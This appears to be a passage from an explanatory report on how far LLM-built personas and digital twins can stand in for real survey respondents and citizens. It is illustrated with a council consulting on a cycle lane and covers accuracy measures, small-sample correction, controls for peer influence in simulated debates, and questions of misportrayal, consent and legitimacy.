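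Elections are a useful test because the result comes in after the forecast and doesn't depend on anyone's survey. Verasight's *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* compared forecasts of the margin between the two parties in 14 races. The root-mean-square error, which gives extra weight to large misses, was 8.3 points for the synthetic polls and 6.4 for averages of real polls from the same day. An error of 8.3 points in the margin is only about four points in each party's share. But the synthetic polls did worse than the real ones even though a Senate race comes with past results, known candidates and months of published polling.

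### Agents built from 1,052 interviews

The strongest case for simulated individuals comes from the agents that Joon Sung Park and his colleagues built from two-hour interviews. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins Reveals Strengths, Weaknesses and Opportunities*, give their result on the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, as 85%. This is not the share of answers that the agents got right. It is normalised accuracy, which allows for the fact that people don't always agree with themselves:

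$$\text{normalised accuracy} = \frac{\text{agent's agreement with the person}}{\text{person's agreement with their own answers when asked again}}$$

Suppose the real shoe-shop owner answers 100 questions, then answers them again later and gives the same reply to 80. Her agent matches 68 of her original answers and gets the other 32 wrong. Its normalised accuracy is 68 / 80, or 85%.

Dividing by the person's own consistency is reasonable, because if the owner herself can't reproduce a fifth of her answers, it would be unfair to blame the agent for missing all of those. But the normalised score can exceed 100%. If she would answer a question "yes" on 80% of occasions and "no" on the rest, two of her own answers would match 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time. An agent that always said "yes" would match her 80% of the time, for a normalised accuracy of 118%.

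The more serious difficulty is that it isn't obvious what normalised accuracy random answers would get. The digital copies in Twin 2K 500, which answered few of PICon's questions, averaged 72% accuracy on questions held back for testing. People agreed with their own earlier answers 81.7% of the time, so the copies' normalised accuracy was 72 / 81.7, or 88%. In a later set of studies with the same group of people, Peng and colleagues found that random answers scored 62.9% for accuracy, because their measure gives partial credit for near misses. Dividing that by the same 81.7% would give random answers a normalised accuracy of 77%. The comparison is rough because the questions differed, but it shows how much of a high percentage may come from the scoring method.

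This floor doesn't apply to the 85%, because the interview agents were scored on different questions. The result is still important, since two hours of a person's own words cover much more than a list of demographics. For a council, it is evidence that interviewing six traders would be worthwhile if the staff wanted agents of those six, but it doesn't show that the six would represent the other traders. *AI-generated survey data* also reports that the interview agents had no advantage in economic games, in which players make choices about money instead of stating opinions.

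### Nineteen new studies with digital twins

Old surveys and published experiments may be in a model's training text, so agents could do well on them by recalling the results. Peng and colleagues, in a paper later retitled *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors*, reduced this risk by including new and unpublished studies. They ran 19 studies on topics such as politics, privacy, luxury goods and job preferences, and registered their 164 outcomes in advance.

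Each twin's prompt contained one person's 500 answers from the Twin 2K 500 collection and ran to about 128,000 characters. The questions covered personality, reasoning, spending and background, and took people an average of 145 minutes. GPT-4.1 then answered each new study as that person, and the researchers compared its answers with the real person's.

| Measure | Result for the twins | Something to compare it with |
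|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | 74.8% | 62.9% for random answers |
| Average correlation with people's answers | 0.20 | 1 for a perfect match in ranking and spacing |
| Average distance from the human mean | 0.35 standard deviations | About the error from asking ten people |
| Outcomes with less spread than people's answers | 154 of 164 | About half, if the twins erred equally in both directions |

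Accuracy here is 1 minus the average difference between the twin's rating and the person's, as a fraction of the scale's range. If the shop owner rates the lane 2 on a scale from 1 to 5 and her twin rates it 3, the difference is a quarter of the range and the accuracy is 75%. A twin that always picks the middle of the scale therefore scores at least 50%.

The most informative comparison was with agents given only 14 demographic facts. They did not differ significantly from the full twins in accuracy, and they estimated the population's average answers no worse. But the extra 500 answers improved the correlation, meaning that the full twins were better at predicting who would score higher than whom.

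For one outcome, a feeling of lacking control, the correlation rose from 0.11 with demographics alone to 0.56 with the full persona. Accuracy rose only from 89.2% to 90.7%. Most people gave similar answers, so an agent could come close to all of them without knowing anything about the individuals. Whether the full persona's long prompt seems worthwhile therefore depends on which measure is used.

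An ordinary machine-learning program would have needed to train on answers from about 180 people in each study to match the twins' correlation. The twins needed no such answers, which is an advantage for a team that wants to rank individuals on something new. The table's third row is less encouraging, because a council that wanted only the town's average opinion could estimate it about as well by asking ten randomly chosen residents.

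The twins did better on social and personality questions than on political ones. They were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate politics. A cycle lane is a political question, so twins may be less accurate on it, and they may well be least accurate for the residents a council hears from least.

### Why the verdicts differ

The 85% figure gives a more favourable impression of the agents than the correlation of 0.20, but both can be correct, partly because researchers calculate correlations in different ways. Peng and colleagues calculated theirs across people for each question, and they point out that the study of 1,052 people calculated its correlation across questions for each person.

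Suppose the council asks its traders whether the bins should be emptied, whether the lane is a good idea and whether parking fees should double. Nearly everyone will agree with the first, as the council already knows, opinion will divide on the second, and nearly everyone will reject the third. An agent that knows only this overall pattern can predict roughly how each trader's answers vary from question to question, so its correlation across questions will be high. But it can't tell which traders like the lane, so its correlation across traders on that question will be close to zero.

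How closely models match people also depends on the task. In a 2024 version of a study that *Nature* published in August 2026, Ashwini Ashokkumar and colleagues used GPT-4 to simulate how Americans would respond in 70 survey experiments. The effects it predicted had a correlation of 0.85 with the measured effects, and its predictions stayed accurate for unpublished studies that couldn't have been in its training text.

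Predicting an effect can be easier than predicting a level of support, because subtracting the result for one version of a question from the result for the other removes any error they share. Suppose 50% of residents support the lane as drawn and 58% support it with a loading bay, while the agents' figures are 80% and 90%. The agents overestimate support by about 30 points in both cases, but they estimate the effect of the loading bay at 10 points, close to the true effect of 8. A council should therefore take the agents' preference for the loading bay seriously but ignore their estimate of support.

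Predicted effects can also correlate highly with the real ones and still be too large. If every prediction were double the real effect, the correlation would be 1. Peng and colleagues note that models tend to overestimate effects, though they often get the direction right. Results also vary between sets of experiments. An earlier test of the Twin 2K 500 twins reproduced only about half of the effects its researchers looked for. An average effect can also hide errors within groups, as it did in Cai and colleagues' housing study.

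These results contradict each other less than they appear to. Agents built from detailed records of real people can partly predict how those people rank relative to one another. Models can often predict which of two messages or designs will be more popular. There is much weaker evidence that they can estimate a new community's level of support or how its groups differ, which is usually what a council wants from a simulated public.

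### Correcting the simulation with a small real sample

A council can still use a biased simulation if it also surveys some real people, because their answers show how large the bias is. Suppose its staff write a persona for every adult in the town from public records, and 70% of the personas support the lane. The staff then survey 100 real residents, and 55% support it. Among the personas of those same 100 residents, 68% support it, which is 13 percentage points higher.

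The personas overstated support among these residents by 68 − 55 = 13 points. If the overstatement is similar across the town, the corrected figure is

$$70 - (68 - 55) = 57$$

or 57%. Survey statisticians call this a difference estimator. The same sum can be written as 55 + (70 − 68), which makes the simulation's contribution easier to see. The real residents supply the 55. The simulation adds two points, because it suggests that the 100 people in the sample were slightly less favourable to the lane than the town as a whole.

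The method doesn't require accurate personas. If they had given 90% for the town and 88% for the sample, the answer would still be 57%. It does depend on several other conditions:

- The staff must choose the 100 people at random from the same population that the personas cover, or weight their answers to make up for the difference. People who turn up to a consultation about a cycle lane are not a random sample.
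- They must build all the personas from the same kinds of information, with the same model and prompt. If they interview the 100 residents first and put the interviews into those personas only, the 13 points will no longer apply to the rest.
- No persona may contain its own person's answer about the lane.
- People and personas must answer the same question about the same version of the plan.

The 100 respondents must also be real people. Pew Research Center warns that anyone can sign up for an opt-in survey panel, which pays its respondents. A person running five AI accounts, each completing 200 surveys a day at $1 apiece, could in theory make $30,000 a month. A council that bought its sample from such a panel might be correcting its agents' answers with answers that another AI had generated.

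### What the correction does to the margin of error

With 100 people alone, the estimate is 55% with a margin of error of about 9.8 points either way, at the usual 95% level. The corrected estimate has a margin of roughly

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{s_f^2}{N} + \frac{s_d^2}{n}}$$

where *N* is the number of personas, *n* is the number of real people, *s*_f² is the variance of the personas' answers and *s*_d² is the variance of the difference between each person and their own persona. With thousands of personas, the first term almost vanishes. The second doesn't, because it depends on how many people the staff asked and how well each persona matches its person.

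The difference is 0 when a persona matches its person, 1 when only the persona supports the lane, and −1 when only the person does. Its variance is therefore the share of mismatches minus 0.13², the square of the average difference. If 17 of the 100 personas don't match their person, the variance is 0.17 − 0.017 = 0.153, and the margin of error is 1.96 × √(0.153 / 100), or 7.7 points.

| Personas that match their own person | Corrected estimate | Margin of error |
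|---|---|---|
| 83 of 100 | 57% | ± 7.7 points |
| 73 of 100 | 57% | ± 9.9 points |
| 59 of 100 | 57% | ± 12.3 points |

All three sets of personas give 68% support in the sample and lead to an estimate of 57%. But only the best set makes the estimate more precise than the survey alone, and with the worst set the council would have done better to leave the simulation out.

Staff can avoid that loss by applying only part of the two-point adjustment, and less of it when the personas match poorly. With the best choice, the variance of the estimate falls to 1 − *r*² of what the survey alone would give, where *r* is the correlation between people's answers and their personas'. If *r* is 0.7, surveying 100 people gives as precise an estimate as surveying about 196 without the simulation. If *r* is 0.2, the average that Peng and colleagues found for their detailed twins, the equivalent is about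 104, so building a persona for everyone in town would replace only about four interviews.

A single correction also can't fix the estimates for separate groups. If the personas overstate support by 30 points among drivers and understate it by 10 among cyclists, subtracting 13 points from both would leave the drivers' figure 17 points too high and the cyclists' 23 points too low. Each group needs its own correction, based on answers from its real members. But a random sample of 100 might include only eight people over 75, and their answers would have a margin of error of about 35 points. The staff would have to survey many more older residents to say anything useful about them.

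## Testing whether discussion changes the agents' minds

A council that questions its agents before and after the simulated meeting will probably find that some have changed sides. Suppose the delivery driver's agent opposes the cycle lane at first. In round two it says the wheelchair user's point about ramps has persuaded it that the street needs redesigning, and in the last private survey it supports the lane. The transcript can't establish that the point about ramps caused the switch, because the driver's agent might have switched without hearing it.

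### Why a lively transcript isn't enough

People in discussions often credit one another with changing their minds, so a language model that continues a discussion plausibly will write such lines too. The reasons an agent gives may also come after its decision. In *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) interrupted agents that had just read the others' messages and made them answer before writing any reasoning. With Qwen3.5-9B, 65% of the agents that went on to change their answer already gave the new one when interrupted, compared with 22% of those that changed their answer while reconsidering alone. So the messages did have an effect, but much of the reasoning in the transcript came too late to have caused the changes. These agents had no personas, and many of the questions they were asked had correct answers.

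Agents can also sound friendly or hostile in a discussion without changing their answers. Qian (2026), in *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?*, had groups of two or three models discuss 50 opinion questions under friendly, neutral or hostile instructions. Depending on the models, 71% to 96% of replies declared strong agreement under friendly instructions, compared with 10% to 19% under hostile ones. Yet in 92% to 97% of comparisons, a model's last answer was the same as its first.

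### Controls for peer influence

To find out whether agents influence one another, researchers have to run the same agents again with the influence removed.

| Condition | What happens | What it isolates |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Each agent reads everyone and speaks | Nothing, since any cause could be at work |
| Sealed monologue | Each agent speaks as often but sees only its own turns | Changes that need no other agents |
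| Asking again | Each agent repeats the private survey without speaking | Instability in the answer itself |
| Restated position | A debate in which the prompt first reminds each agent of its side | Changes that depend on the agent not knowing where it started |

The control that needs the fewest resources is *asking again* without any discussion. *Network Topology Does Not Matter* (2026) uses a version of this for numerical estimates, in which the last message asks the model to reconsider without mentioning anyone else's view.

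The sealed monologue is the most informative, but a single comparison can mislead because two runs of the same monologue also differ. Jang and colleagues, whose Korean personas matched national surveys so poorly, therefore ran each monologue twice. If *D* is the number of agents on one side after the debate, and *M* and *M*′ are the numbers after the two monologues, the effect of hearing others is roughly

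$$|D - M| - |M - M'|$$

Suppose two of the council's six agents support the lane after the debate, four after the monologue and three after the monologue's rerun. The debate and the monologue differ by two agents, and the monologue and its rerun differ by one, so the result is 2 − 1, or one agent. The result from a single meeting means little and can even be negative, so the staff would have to average it over many meetings.

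### Six agents, three rounds

Jang and colleagues put six personas in each group, three on each side of a policy question according to their private survey answers. The agents spoke once per round for three rounds and answered the survey again after each round. Between 35% and 50% of them changed sides, depending on the question. The researchers could form balanced groups for seven questions, and on six of these the even split became a clear majority.

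They then put the same agents through sealed monologues. The table shows how many of the six agents in a group held the first position at the end, averaged over 20 groups per question. All the agents used GPT-6-sol.

| Position | Debate | Monologue |
|---|---|---|
| Protect the environment before economic growth | 5.70 | 5.70 |
| Use penalties before voluntary efforts | 2.50 | 1.95 |
| Prepare for floods and heat before changing energy sources | 5.95 | 6.00 |
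| Develop solar and wind before recycling | 1.50 | 1.45 |
| Expand childcare before improving teaching | 5.55 | 5.80 |
| Give families tax cuts before cash | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Relax income limits on home loans before reserving more homes | 5.70 | 5.55 |

For five of the six models tested, all but Qwen-3.8-flash, Jang and colleagues could establish that the average difference between debate and monologue was within half an agent in either direction. Peers still affected individual groups. By the calculation above, hearing others shifted about 0.32 agents per group with GPT-6-sol, mostly on the question about penalties, the only one that divided the personas fairly evenly to begin with.

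Asking the agents again without any discussion changed 16% of answers (5% to 30%, depending on the model), even at a temperature of 0. But the groups stayed close to an even split, so unstable answers alone can't explain the large majorities. Those formed only when the agents spoke, though not necessarily to one another.

"Changing sides" is a misleading phrase here because the prompt for the first speech didn't tell the agent what it had answered in the private survey. Unlike a real resident, who would remember opposing the lane, each agent had to work out its position again when it first spoke. Some agents that appeared to change their minds may have been choosing a second time without knowing their first answer.

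The way the researchers formed the groups made such changes more likely. About 98% of personas had favoured relaxing the limits on home loans, so a balanced group had to include three of the dozen or so that hadn't. When those three chose again, they mostly favoured relaxing the limits too. Unanimous groups could also change their view. With GPT-6-luna, groups in which all six agents initially preferred better teaching ended with all six preferring childcare.

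### Reminding agents of their side

Jang and colleagues next added one line to the first speaking prompt, stating which side the agent supported. Without the line, 40% to 50% of agents changed sides in every model. When the line restated the agent's own survey answer, no more than 15% changed sides, and none did with GPT-6-sol. Having the agent argue for its side in an opening speech worked about as well.

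The Korean study's two model judges rated debates in which no agent changed sides just as highly as ordinary ones. They scored ten ordinary groups, in which 47% of agents changed sides, and 30 groups in which a reminder or an opening speech had kept every agent from doing so. The groups with no changes scored slightly higher for justification (1.98 against 1.94 out of 3) and for replying to others (0.96 against 0.85 out of 1), much higher for respect (1.95 against 1.25 out of 2), and lower only for appeals to the common good (1.24 against 1.31 out of 2). Sealed monologues also scored at least as well as the debates on every measure that can apply to someone talking alone. A council that used these scores to choose its best simulated meeting could easily pick one in which no agent had reconsidered anything.

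### Cases where other agents do matter

Agents do sometimes influence one another. In *Redundancy Is Not Independence*, Fadel, Fahs and colleagues (2026) had 25 persona agents discuss abortion, climate policy, immigration and the direction of national politics for ten rounds, and ran the same agents alone for comparison. They measured the spread of opinion as the variance of stances on a scale from −1 to 1.

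Agents working alone lost 44% of their initial variance on average, while those in groups lost 70% to 86%, depending on who could read whom. In 98 of 108 runs, the group ended with less variance than the same agents alone. In 53 runs, every agent that still held a stance was on the same side. Almost all the loss among agents working alone came between the first and second rounds. This may be partly because only the first prompt told agents to match the strength of their wording to their assigned stance.

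Several differences could explain why peers mattered more here than in the Korean debates. Fadel and colleagues used older models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, larger groups and more rounds, and they measured how strongly agents held their opinions as well as which side they took. Their prompt also reminded every agent of its initial belief in each round. If the reminder worked as it did in the Korean experiment, it would have kept the solitary agents close to their initial opinions, leaving more room for peers to make a difference.

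Batra and colleagues also found that peers had a large effect. After 12 rounds, 94% to 99% of groups that began divided were unanimous, compared with about 36% when the agents only reconsidered alone. The council therefore can't assume either result and has to run the monologue with its own model, personas and question. The Longaví simulation didn't include this test.

### A real poll on two nuclear reactors

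A control shows whether agents influence one another, but not whether they change their minds as people would. To test that, Jang and colleagues used a real case from 2017, when South Korea's government stopped work on two partly built nuclear reactors, Shin-Kori 5 and 6, and a citizens' panel considered whether to resume it. Organisers surveyed the panel before it received any information, after it had studied the arguments, and after a three-day discussion session.

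For each of six models, the researchers built 498 agents from the records of real people who had answered the first survey. The chosen records matched the panel's mix of initial opinion, sex and age, but didn't necessarily come from panel members. Each persona included age, sex, province, occupation and party. The agents answered the survey, read a short summary of each side's case, answered again, and debated in 83 groups of six. The figures are the percentage in favour of resuming construction among those who took a side.

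| | Before information | After reading | After debate | After monologue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Real panel** | 57.0 | 59.3 | 59.2 | |
| GPT-6-sol | 47.0 | 41.0 | 44.2 | 45.8 |
| GPT-6-luna | 69.5 | 63.3 | 45.0 | 47.6 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 43.2 | 38.6 | 49.1 | 47.8 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1 | 28.7 | 34.0 | 30.6 | 27.9 |
| Claude-Haiku-5.5 | 51.4 | 34.7 | 36.9 | 45.6 |
| Qwen-3.8-flash | 89.0 | 61.4 | 43.0 | 48.6 |

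All six models ended with a majority for halting construction, whereas the panel favoured resuming it. Reading the summaries moved the panel slightly towards resuming and five of the six models towards halting. GPT-6-luna was four points from the panel after the reading stage, so a researcher who stopped there might have called it accurate. The debate then moved it 18 points towards halting, and the monologue moved it almost as far.

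Unlike the survey personas, the agents usually showed correctly which of two groups was keener on resuming. They did so in 17 to 21 of the 21 comparisons where the groups of real respondents differed by more than five points. Information about each person's party probably helped. But the agents' percentages for those groups were still off by 10 to 32 points on average.

Three days of discussion did change the panel's views, but its own figures barely show this because they leave out the undecided, who fell from 35.8% of the panel to 3.3%. Counting everyone, support for resuming rose from about 37% (57.0% of the 64.2% who took a side) to about 57%. Most of the undecided had made up their minds, splitting in roughly the same proportions as those who had already taken a side. When agents could choose "undecided", between 11% and 67% did so at first and between 0% and 27% after the debate, so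 most of the models were also inaccurate on this part of the process.

Jang and colleagues acknowledge that their discussion was much more limited than the real one. Over three days, the panel heard expert presentations and asked questions, with moderators present. The agents had two summaries of about 340 Korean characters each and three short turns. A better simulation might produce different changes, but it couldn't correct the errors in the first column, where five of the six models were already significantly wrong before the agents had read or said anything.

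### The known outcome and the effect of a label

Because the poll is famous in South Korea, the models might have been reproducing its result from memory. All six could recall that the panel had recommended resuming construction. The researchers repeated the experiment with an invented plant, Garam 1 and 2, and removed the place names that identified the site. No model's result was more than two points closer to the panel's than before, and three were further away. GPT-6-luna's final support for resuming fell from 45% to 19%.

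So knowing the outcome doesn't explain why the agents failed to predict it. If anything, the real name may have made some of them look more accurate by pulling their answers towards the actual result. The disguise was incomplete, because the summaries kept the construction costs and a reference to a well-known earthquake nearby.

The researchers also tested how much it matters who makes an argument. They gave each agent a statement that opposed its current position and changed only the label in front of the statement.

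| Label on the statement | GPT-6-sol agents that switched | Range across the six models |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's own last turn | 93% | 81% to 93% |
| No source | 75% | 36% to 91% |
| An expert | 34% | 15% to 76% |
| Another participant | 18% | 10% to 57% |

In five of the six models, agents were least likely to follow a fellow participant. That fits the similarity between debates and monologues, since agents that discount their peers will reach much the same views without them. Nobody ran the experiment on people, who may also trust an expert more than a stranger, so it doesn't show that the agents discount their peers too much.

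The top row is limited evidence about persuasion. A label claiming that the agent has just argued for halting the reactors also assigns it a side, so the consistent answer is to keep supporting the halt. Batra and colleagues saw the same pattern in models without personas. Relabelling another agent's message as the model's own changed its preference 39 to 45 times as much as moving the message to a different place in the prompt.

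### The same comments, read by people and by agents

A panel's totals can't show whether each agent changed its mind as its human counterpart did. In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026) compared individual agents with their human counterparts, using responses from 391 people in the UK. Each person rated a statement from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), read three Reddit comments, rated the statement again and ranked the comments by how convincing they were. They did this for universal basic income, penalty shootouts in football, and weight-loss drugs.

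Six models then simulated every participant. Each agent received the person's demographics, personality scores, familiarity with the topic and actual first rating, along with the same comments. For five of the models, the agents' final ratings were not significantly too high or too low on average. This is a lenient test, because errors in opposite directions cancel. GPT-5-Mini had the smallest average difference (0.01), but its typical error for an individual was 0.82 points, the second largest. Gemini 3 Flash had the smallest typical error, 0.64 points.

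People mostly kept their first rating, but those who moved sometimes moved a long way. The agents changed more often and by smaller steps, and most of the models placed too many people in the neutral middle. Agents and people also disagreed about which comments were convincing. The researchers compared their rankings with

$$\tau = \frac{N_c - N_d}{N}$$

where *N* is the number of pairs of comments, *N*_c the number that the person and the agent put in the same order, and *N*_d the number they put in opposite orders. Three comments make three pairs, so if the two agree on two of them, τ is (2 − 1)/3, or 0.33. The average was between −0.04 and 0.02 for every model, about what random rankings would give. Models can sometimes predict which message will work better across a whole population, as in the 70 survey experiments, but these agents couldn't tell the council which argument would persuade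 a particular shop owner.

The first rating was essential. When the models had to guess it from the rest of the profile, all six got both the starting and the final opinions wrong. Removing demographics and personality made no consistent difference in the three models tested that way. Pohl and colleagues warn of "simulation drift" in longer discussions. Each round starts from the opinions simulated in the previous one, so even a meeting that begins with residents' real views may soon depend on opinions the models made up.

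The agents in *DEBATE* started with real people's opinions but still converged more than people did. Fine-tuning small models on the human discussions brought convergence closer to the human level, but individual agents still changed their opinions differently from individual people.

### Why agents move, and why they stop

The oldest explanation is that agents drift towards the model's own leaning. Taubenfeld, Dover and colleagues (*Systematic Biases in LLM Simulations of Debates*, 2024) staged debates between simulated Republicans and Democrats, mainly on GPT-3.5, and introduced the private surveys that the Korean researchers later adopted. A third agent, told only "You are an American", represented the model's default view. Its opinions barely changed, while the partisans' opinions moved towards them. This happened even when the third agent wasn't in the debate, and even when Republicans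 talked only to other Republicans, which tends to make real partisans more extreme.

To test the cause directly, they then fine-tuned another model, Mistral 7B, on 2,000 answers it had written as a Republican, and left the debaters' personas unchanged. All the agents, including the Democrats, shifted towards the Republican view. This is strong evidence that the model's leaning affects the outcome, though the models are now very old.

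The Korean results cast doubt on the idea that a model has a single default view. Without a persona, GPT-6-sol always put solar and wind before recycling and almost never put flood defences before changing energy sources. With personas, it strongly favoured the opposite order on both questions, and so did the agents at the end of the debates. So the agents seem to drift towards the answers the model usually gives when playing this kind of person. This would also explain why Qian's models hardly changed their answers, since they had no personas and started from their own default answers.

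Self-consistency can explain why a reminder stops the movement. In one test with GPT-6-sol, no agent that argued for its assigned side in its opening speech later switched. When the researchers hid each agent's own speeches from it during the survey, 47% switched, while hiding an ally's speeches had no effect. The agents apparently read what they have said and answer to match. Without a reminder, the same tendency could produce movement, because an agent whose first speech takes the common side will then stick to that side. Self-consistency may vary in strength, since most models in *Disentangling Interaction and Bias Effects in Opinion Dynamics of Large Language Models* (2025) drifted slightly away from the opinions they first stated.

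Or the agent may treat "You support this side" as an order. When the reminder gave the Shin-Kori agents the real respondents' original answers, and these conflicted with what the agents had said after reading the summaries, 88% to 100% of the agents ended on the side in the reminder. That brought the final totals closer to the panel's, but only because the researchers had put real people's answers into the prompt.

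These two explanations are compatible. The reminder appeared only in the first speaking prompt, so it probably determined the first speech, which then determined the later answers. Jang and colleagues say that their experiments can't separate the possible mechanisms. The council could begin to separate them by wording the reminder as a record ("In last week's survey you opposed the lane") in some runs and as an instruction ("You oppose the lane") in others. If only the instruction keeps the driver's agent from changing its mind, the agent is following the prompt, and the staff shouldn't report its firmness as evidence of how stubborn real drivers would be.

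## Standing in for a community: misportrayal, consent and legitimacy

Suppose the simulated wheelchair user passes every check so far. Its story stays consistent, members of the access panel find it believable, and its answers match those of a good sample of wheelchair users in the town. During the meeting it accepts the two accessible bays round the corner, and the minutes record that wheelchair users agreed to them. A panel member could still complain that nobody asked her, and the test results wouldn't resolve her complaint.

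### Resembling people and speaking for them

Her complaint depends on a second meaning of "represent". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation* explains the distinction, which the political theorist Hanna Pitkin drew in 1967. In descriptive representation, a representative resembles the people she represents and is judged by how accurate the likeness is. In formalistic representation, people authorise the representative by giving her the position, for example by voting, and can later hold her accountable by demanding an explanation or removing her.

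A perfect score on tests of fidelity would not entitle an agent to act for a community, because those tests measure only resemblance. A stranger who happens to share all of a community's opinions has no right to act for it, while an elected councillor does, even if she is older and richer than everyone who voted for her.

A simulated jury with the same mix of ages and opinions as a real one would have no authority, which the phrase "representative sample" makes easy to miss. Chasalow and Levy (2021), in *Representativeness in Statistics, Politics, and Machine Learning*, trace the statistical idea to the 1890s, when Anders Nicolai Kiaer argued that a sample could be an "approximate miniature" of a population. Juries and some citizens' panels borrow the idea by drawing members at random. But real jurors are people who can ask questions and refuse to agree, and their authority comes from the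 law that convened them.

An agent can still gain a representative's influence. The encyclopedia describes Wendy Salkin's account of informal representatives, whom an audience treats as speaking for a group although nobody elected or appointed them. The audience may rely on their word about what the group wants, or invite them to stand in when the group's interests are at stake. Salkin insists that this treatment isn't authorisation. A council treats an agent in both these ways when it gives the agent the wheelchair user's seat and records its answers in the minutes.

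### Groups as outsiders imagine them

A model that speaks as a member of a group may reproduce what other people say about the group rather than what its members say, and average scores can hide the difference. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten*, trace this to the training text, which rarely identifies its authors. Someone who mentions blindness online may well be sighted, so a prompt containing the word "blind" draws on sighted people's writing too.

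To test this, they recruited 3,200 people in the United States and studied 16 identities based on race, gender, age and disability. Some participants answered as themselves, and others as they imagined a member of the group would. Four models, including GPT-4, answered as each identity 100 times. People and models described in free text what it is like to be a member of the group in American society, and answered two more free-text questions about political topics such as immigration.

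The researchers then used six measures of similarity to test whether each model's answers were closer to the insiders' or the outsiders'. With four models, this gave 24 comparisons per identity for the first question and 48 for the two political questions together. The table shows how often a model's answers were significantly closer to the outsiders'.

| Identity | Life in American society | Political questions |
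|---|---|---|
| White person | 23 of 24 | 15 of 48 |
| Person with impaired vision | 18 of 24 | 27 of 48 |
| Non-binary person | 16 of 24 | 32 of 48 |

In one answer about immigration, GPT-4 spoke as a person with impaired vision and mentioned "not being able to fully see the images of crowds at the border". A blind person with views on immigration has no obvious reason to bring up blindness, though it may be the first thing sighted people think of when they imagine a blind person's politics. Sighted raters may share this stereotype, so they might well find the answer believable.

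The models also flattened groups, giving less varied answers than people on nearly every measure. When they answered as non-binary people, they often described the same difficulty, that others ignore their pronouns, while one human participant explained that either "he" or "they" was fine. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the training objective, which rewards the most likely text. They argue that flattening is most harmful to groups that others have long portrayed as all alike.

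In this study, insiders' and outsiders' answers often didn't differ significantly, so a model that sounded more like outsiders was sometimes only slightly wrong. The effect also disappeared on narrower tasks, such as judging whether a message was offensive. The study didn't include wheelchair users, and its models date from 2023. Flattening persists in at least one newer model, since the Korean personas on GPT-6-sol were far more alike than real people from the same groups. *Inference, Memory, or Stereotypes* (Shor, Kennedy and Austin, 2026) also found weaknesses in how 18 models simulated subgroups. Neither of these later studies tested whether newer models still sound like outsiders.

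### Remedies, and the harms they leave

Wang and colleagues tried three remedies. The first replaced the label "Black man" with a name such as Darnell Pierre, because authors' names appear beside their writing more often than their race does. This usually brought the answers for Black men and women closer to the insiders' answers but did not fully match them. It helped less for White people, and it cannot work for characteristics that names don't indicate, such as using a wheelchair.

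Their second remedy was to raise the temperature. At 1.4, GPT-4 began to produce nonsense, yet its answers were still less varied than people's on three of the four measures.

The third was to drop demographic labels when the aim is only a wide range of ideas. Short personas about pets and favourite meals produced the widest range on three of the four models, and all four reached their widest range without race, gender, age or disability. This fits Yao's finding that an occupation widens the range of opinions more than demographics do. Dropping the labels helps less with the cycle lane, where the objection about ramps comes directly from using a wheelchair.

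Some harms would remain even if a model portrayed people perfectly. Wang and colleagues give examples from the history of disability research. Researchers have blindfolded sighted people instead of recruiting blind people. Relatives and carers of autistic people have pressed for medical treatment, while autistic people wanted accommodations and less stigma. A model that predicted autistic people's wishes exactly would correct the carers' mistake, but autistic people would still have no part in a decision about their own lives. Wang and colleagues also cite the legal scholar Geddes, who warns that once people's choices are easy to predict, letting them decide for themselves will seem burdensome.

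In *The Illusion of Artificial Inclusion*, Agnew, Bergman and colleagues (2024) separate practical objections to replacing human participants with language models, which better models may overcome, from intrinsic ones. A human participant can withhold an answer, withdraw, complain, or report an unethical study to a regulator. An agent that replaces her does none of this on her behalf, so the power passes to whoever runs the software. Consent therefore matters even when the council uses no personal data. For example, a wheelchair user who never agreed to the simulation cannot withdraw from it.

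### Communities that left little text

A model has less text to learn from when a community has written little and others have recorded little about it. Wang and colleagues cite a 2021 estimate that 37% of the world's population had never used the internet, and add that cultures with oral traditions are also hard to learn from text. There are gaps in what models learn about people in wealthy countries too. Agnew and colleagues cite research in which models most readily produced the opinions of liberal, educated, well-paid people and did worse on those of older, religious or widowed people.

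Yet these are often the groups that people most want to simulate. Harvard's Ash Center sees simulated constituents as attractive partly because a campaign can use them to generate data on populations too small to measure well. But if a group is too small to poll, nobody has real answers to check its agents against. Verasight found the largest errors in the smallest groups.

More data may not solve the problem. Luo, Arora and Guirado (2026), in *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy*, point out that historical records of a marginalised group may themselves be products of discrimination. For example, if a town's buses have never had ramps, its travel surveys will show that wheelchair users rarely take the bus. A model could reproduce that pattern accurately and lead a planner to conclude that wheelchair users don't want to take the bus. Once that result is in an official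 report, later modellers may treat it as the baseline.

Luo and colleagues would therefore keep simulations of marginalised groups out of any significant role in policy unless three conditions are met. The community must help produce the data that calibrates the model, the developers must check the output against what members report about their own lives, and the documentation must state which differences within the group the model can't capture.

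### An agent that interviews you first

An agent has a better claim to speak for someone who has told it what to say. Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) tested this at Google DeepMind in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*. They recruited 746 Americans online to match the population on age, gender, race and politics. Each participant went through three processes in random order, each time dividing a budget among four priorities in AI policy, such as limits on government surveillance.

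- In direct discussion, the participant argued in a group with four AI agents.
- With a pluralistic agent, an AI interviewed the participant and then took their place in the group.
- With a single AI, one model interviewed the participant and wrote the budget without any discussion.

Most participants preferred to take part themselves. Average satisfaction, on a scale from 1 to 10, was 7.6 for direct discussion, 6.9 for the pluralistic agent and 6.1 for the single AI. Anthis and colleagues report that pluralistic agents closed 68% of the satisfaction gap between the single AI and direct discussion, and 82% of the fairness gap. The 68% comes from a questionnaire that participants filled in after each process, and other measures of satisfaction give lower figures. The two middle columns of the table below are in standard deviations.

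| Measure | Pluralistic agent's lead over single AI | Direct discussion's lead over single AI | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction, questionnaire after each process | 0.26 | 0.38 | 68% |
| Satisfaction, comparison at the end | 0.33 | 0.57 | 58% |
| Satisfaction, ratings during the process | 0.08 | 0.20 | 40% |
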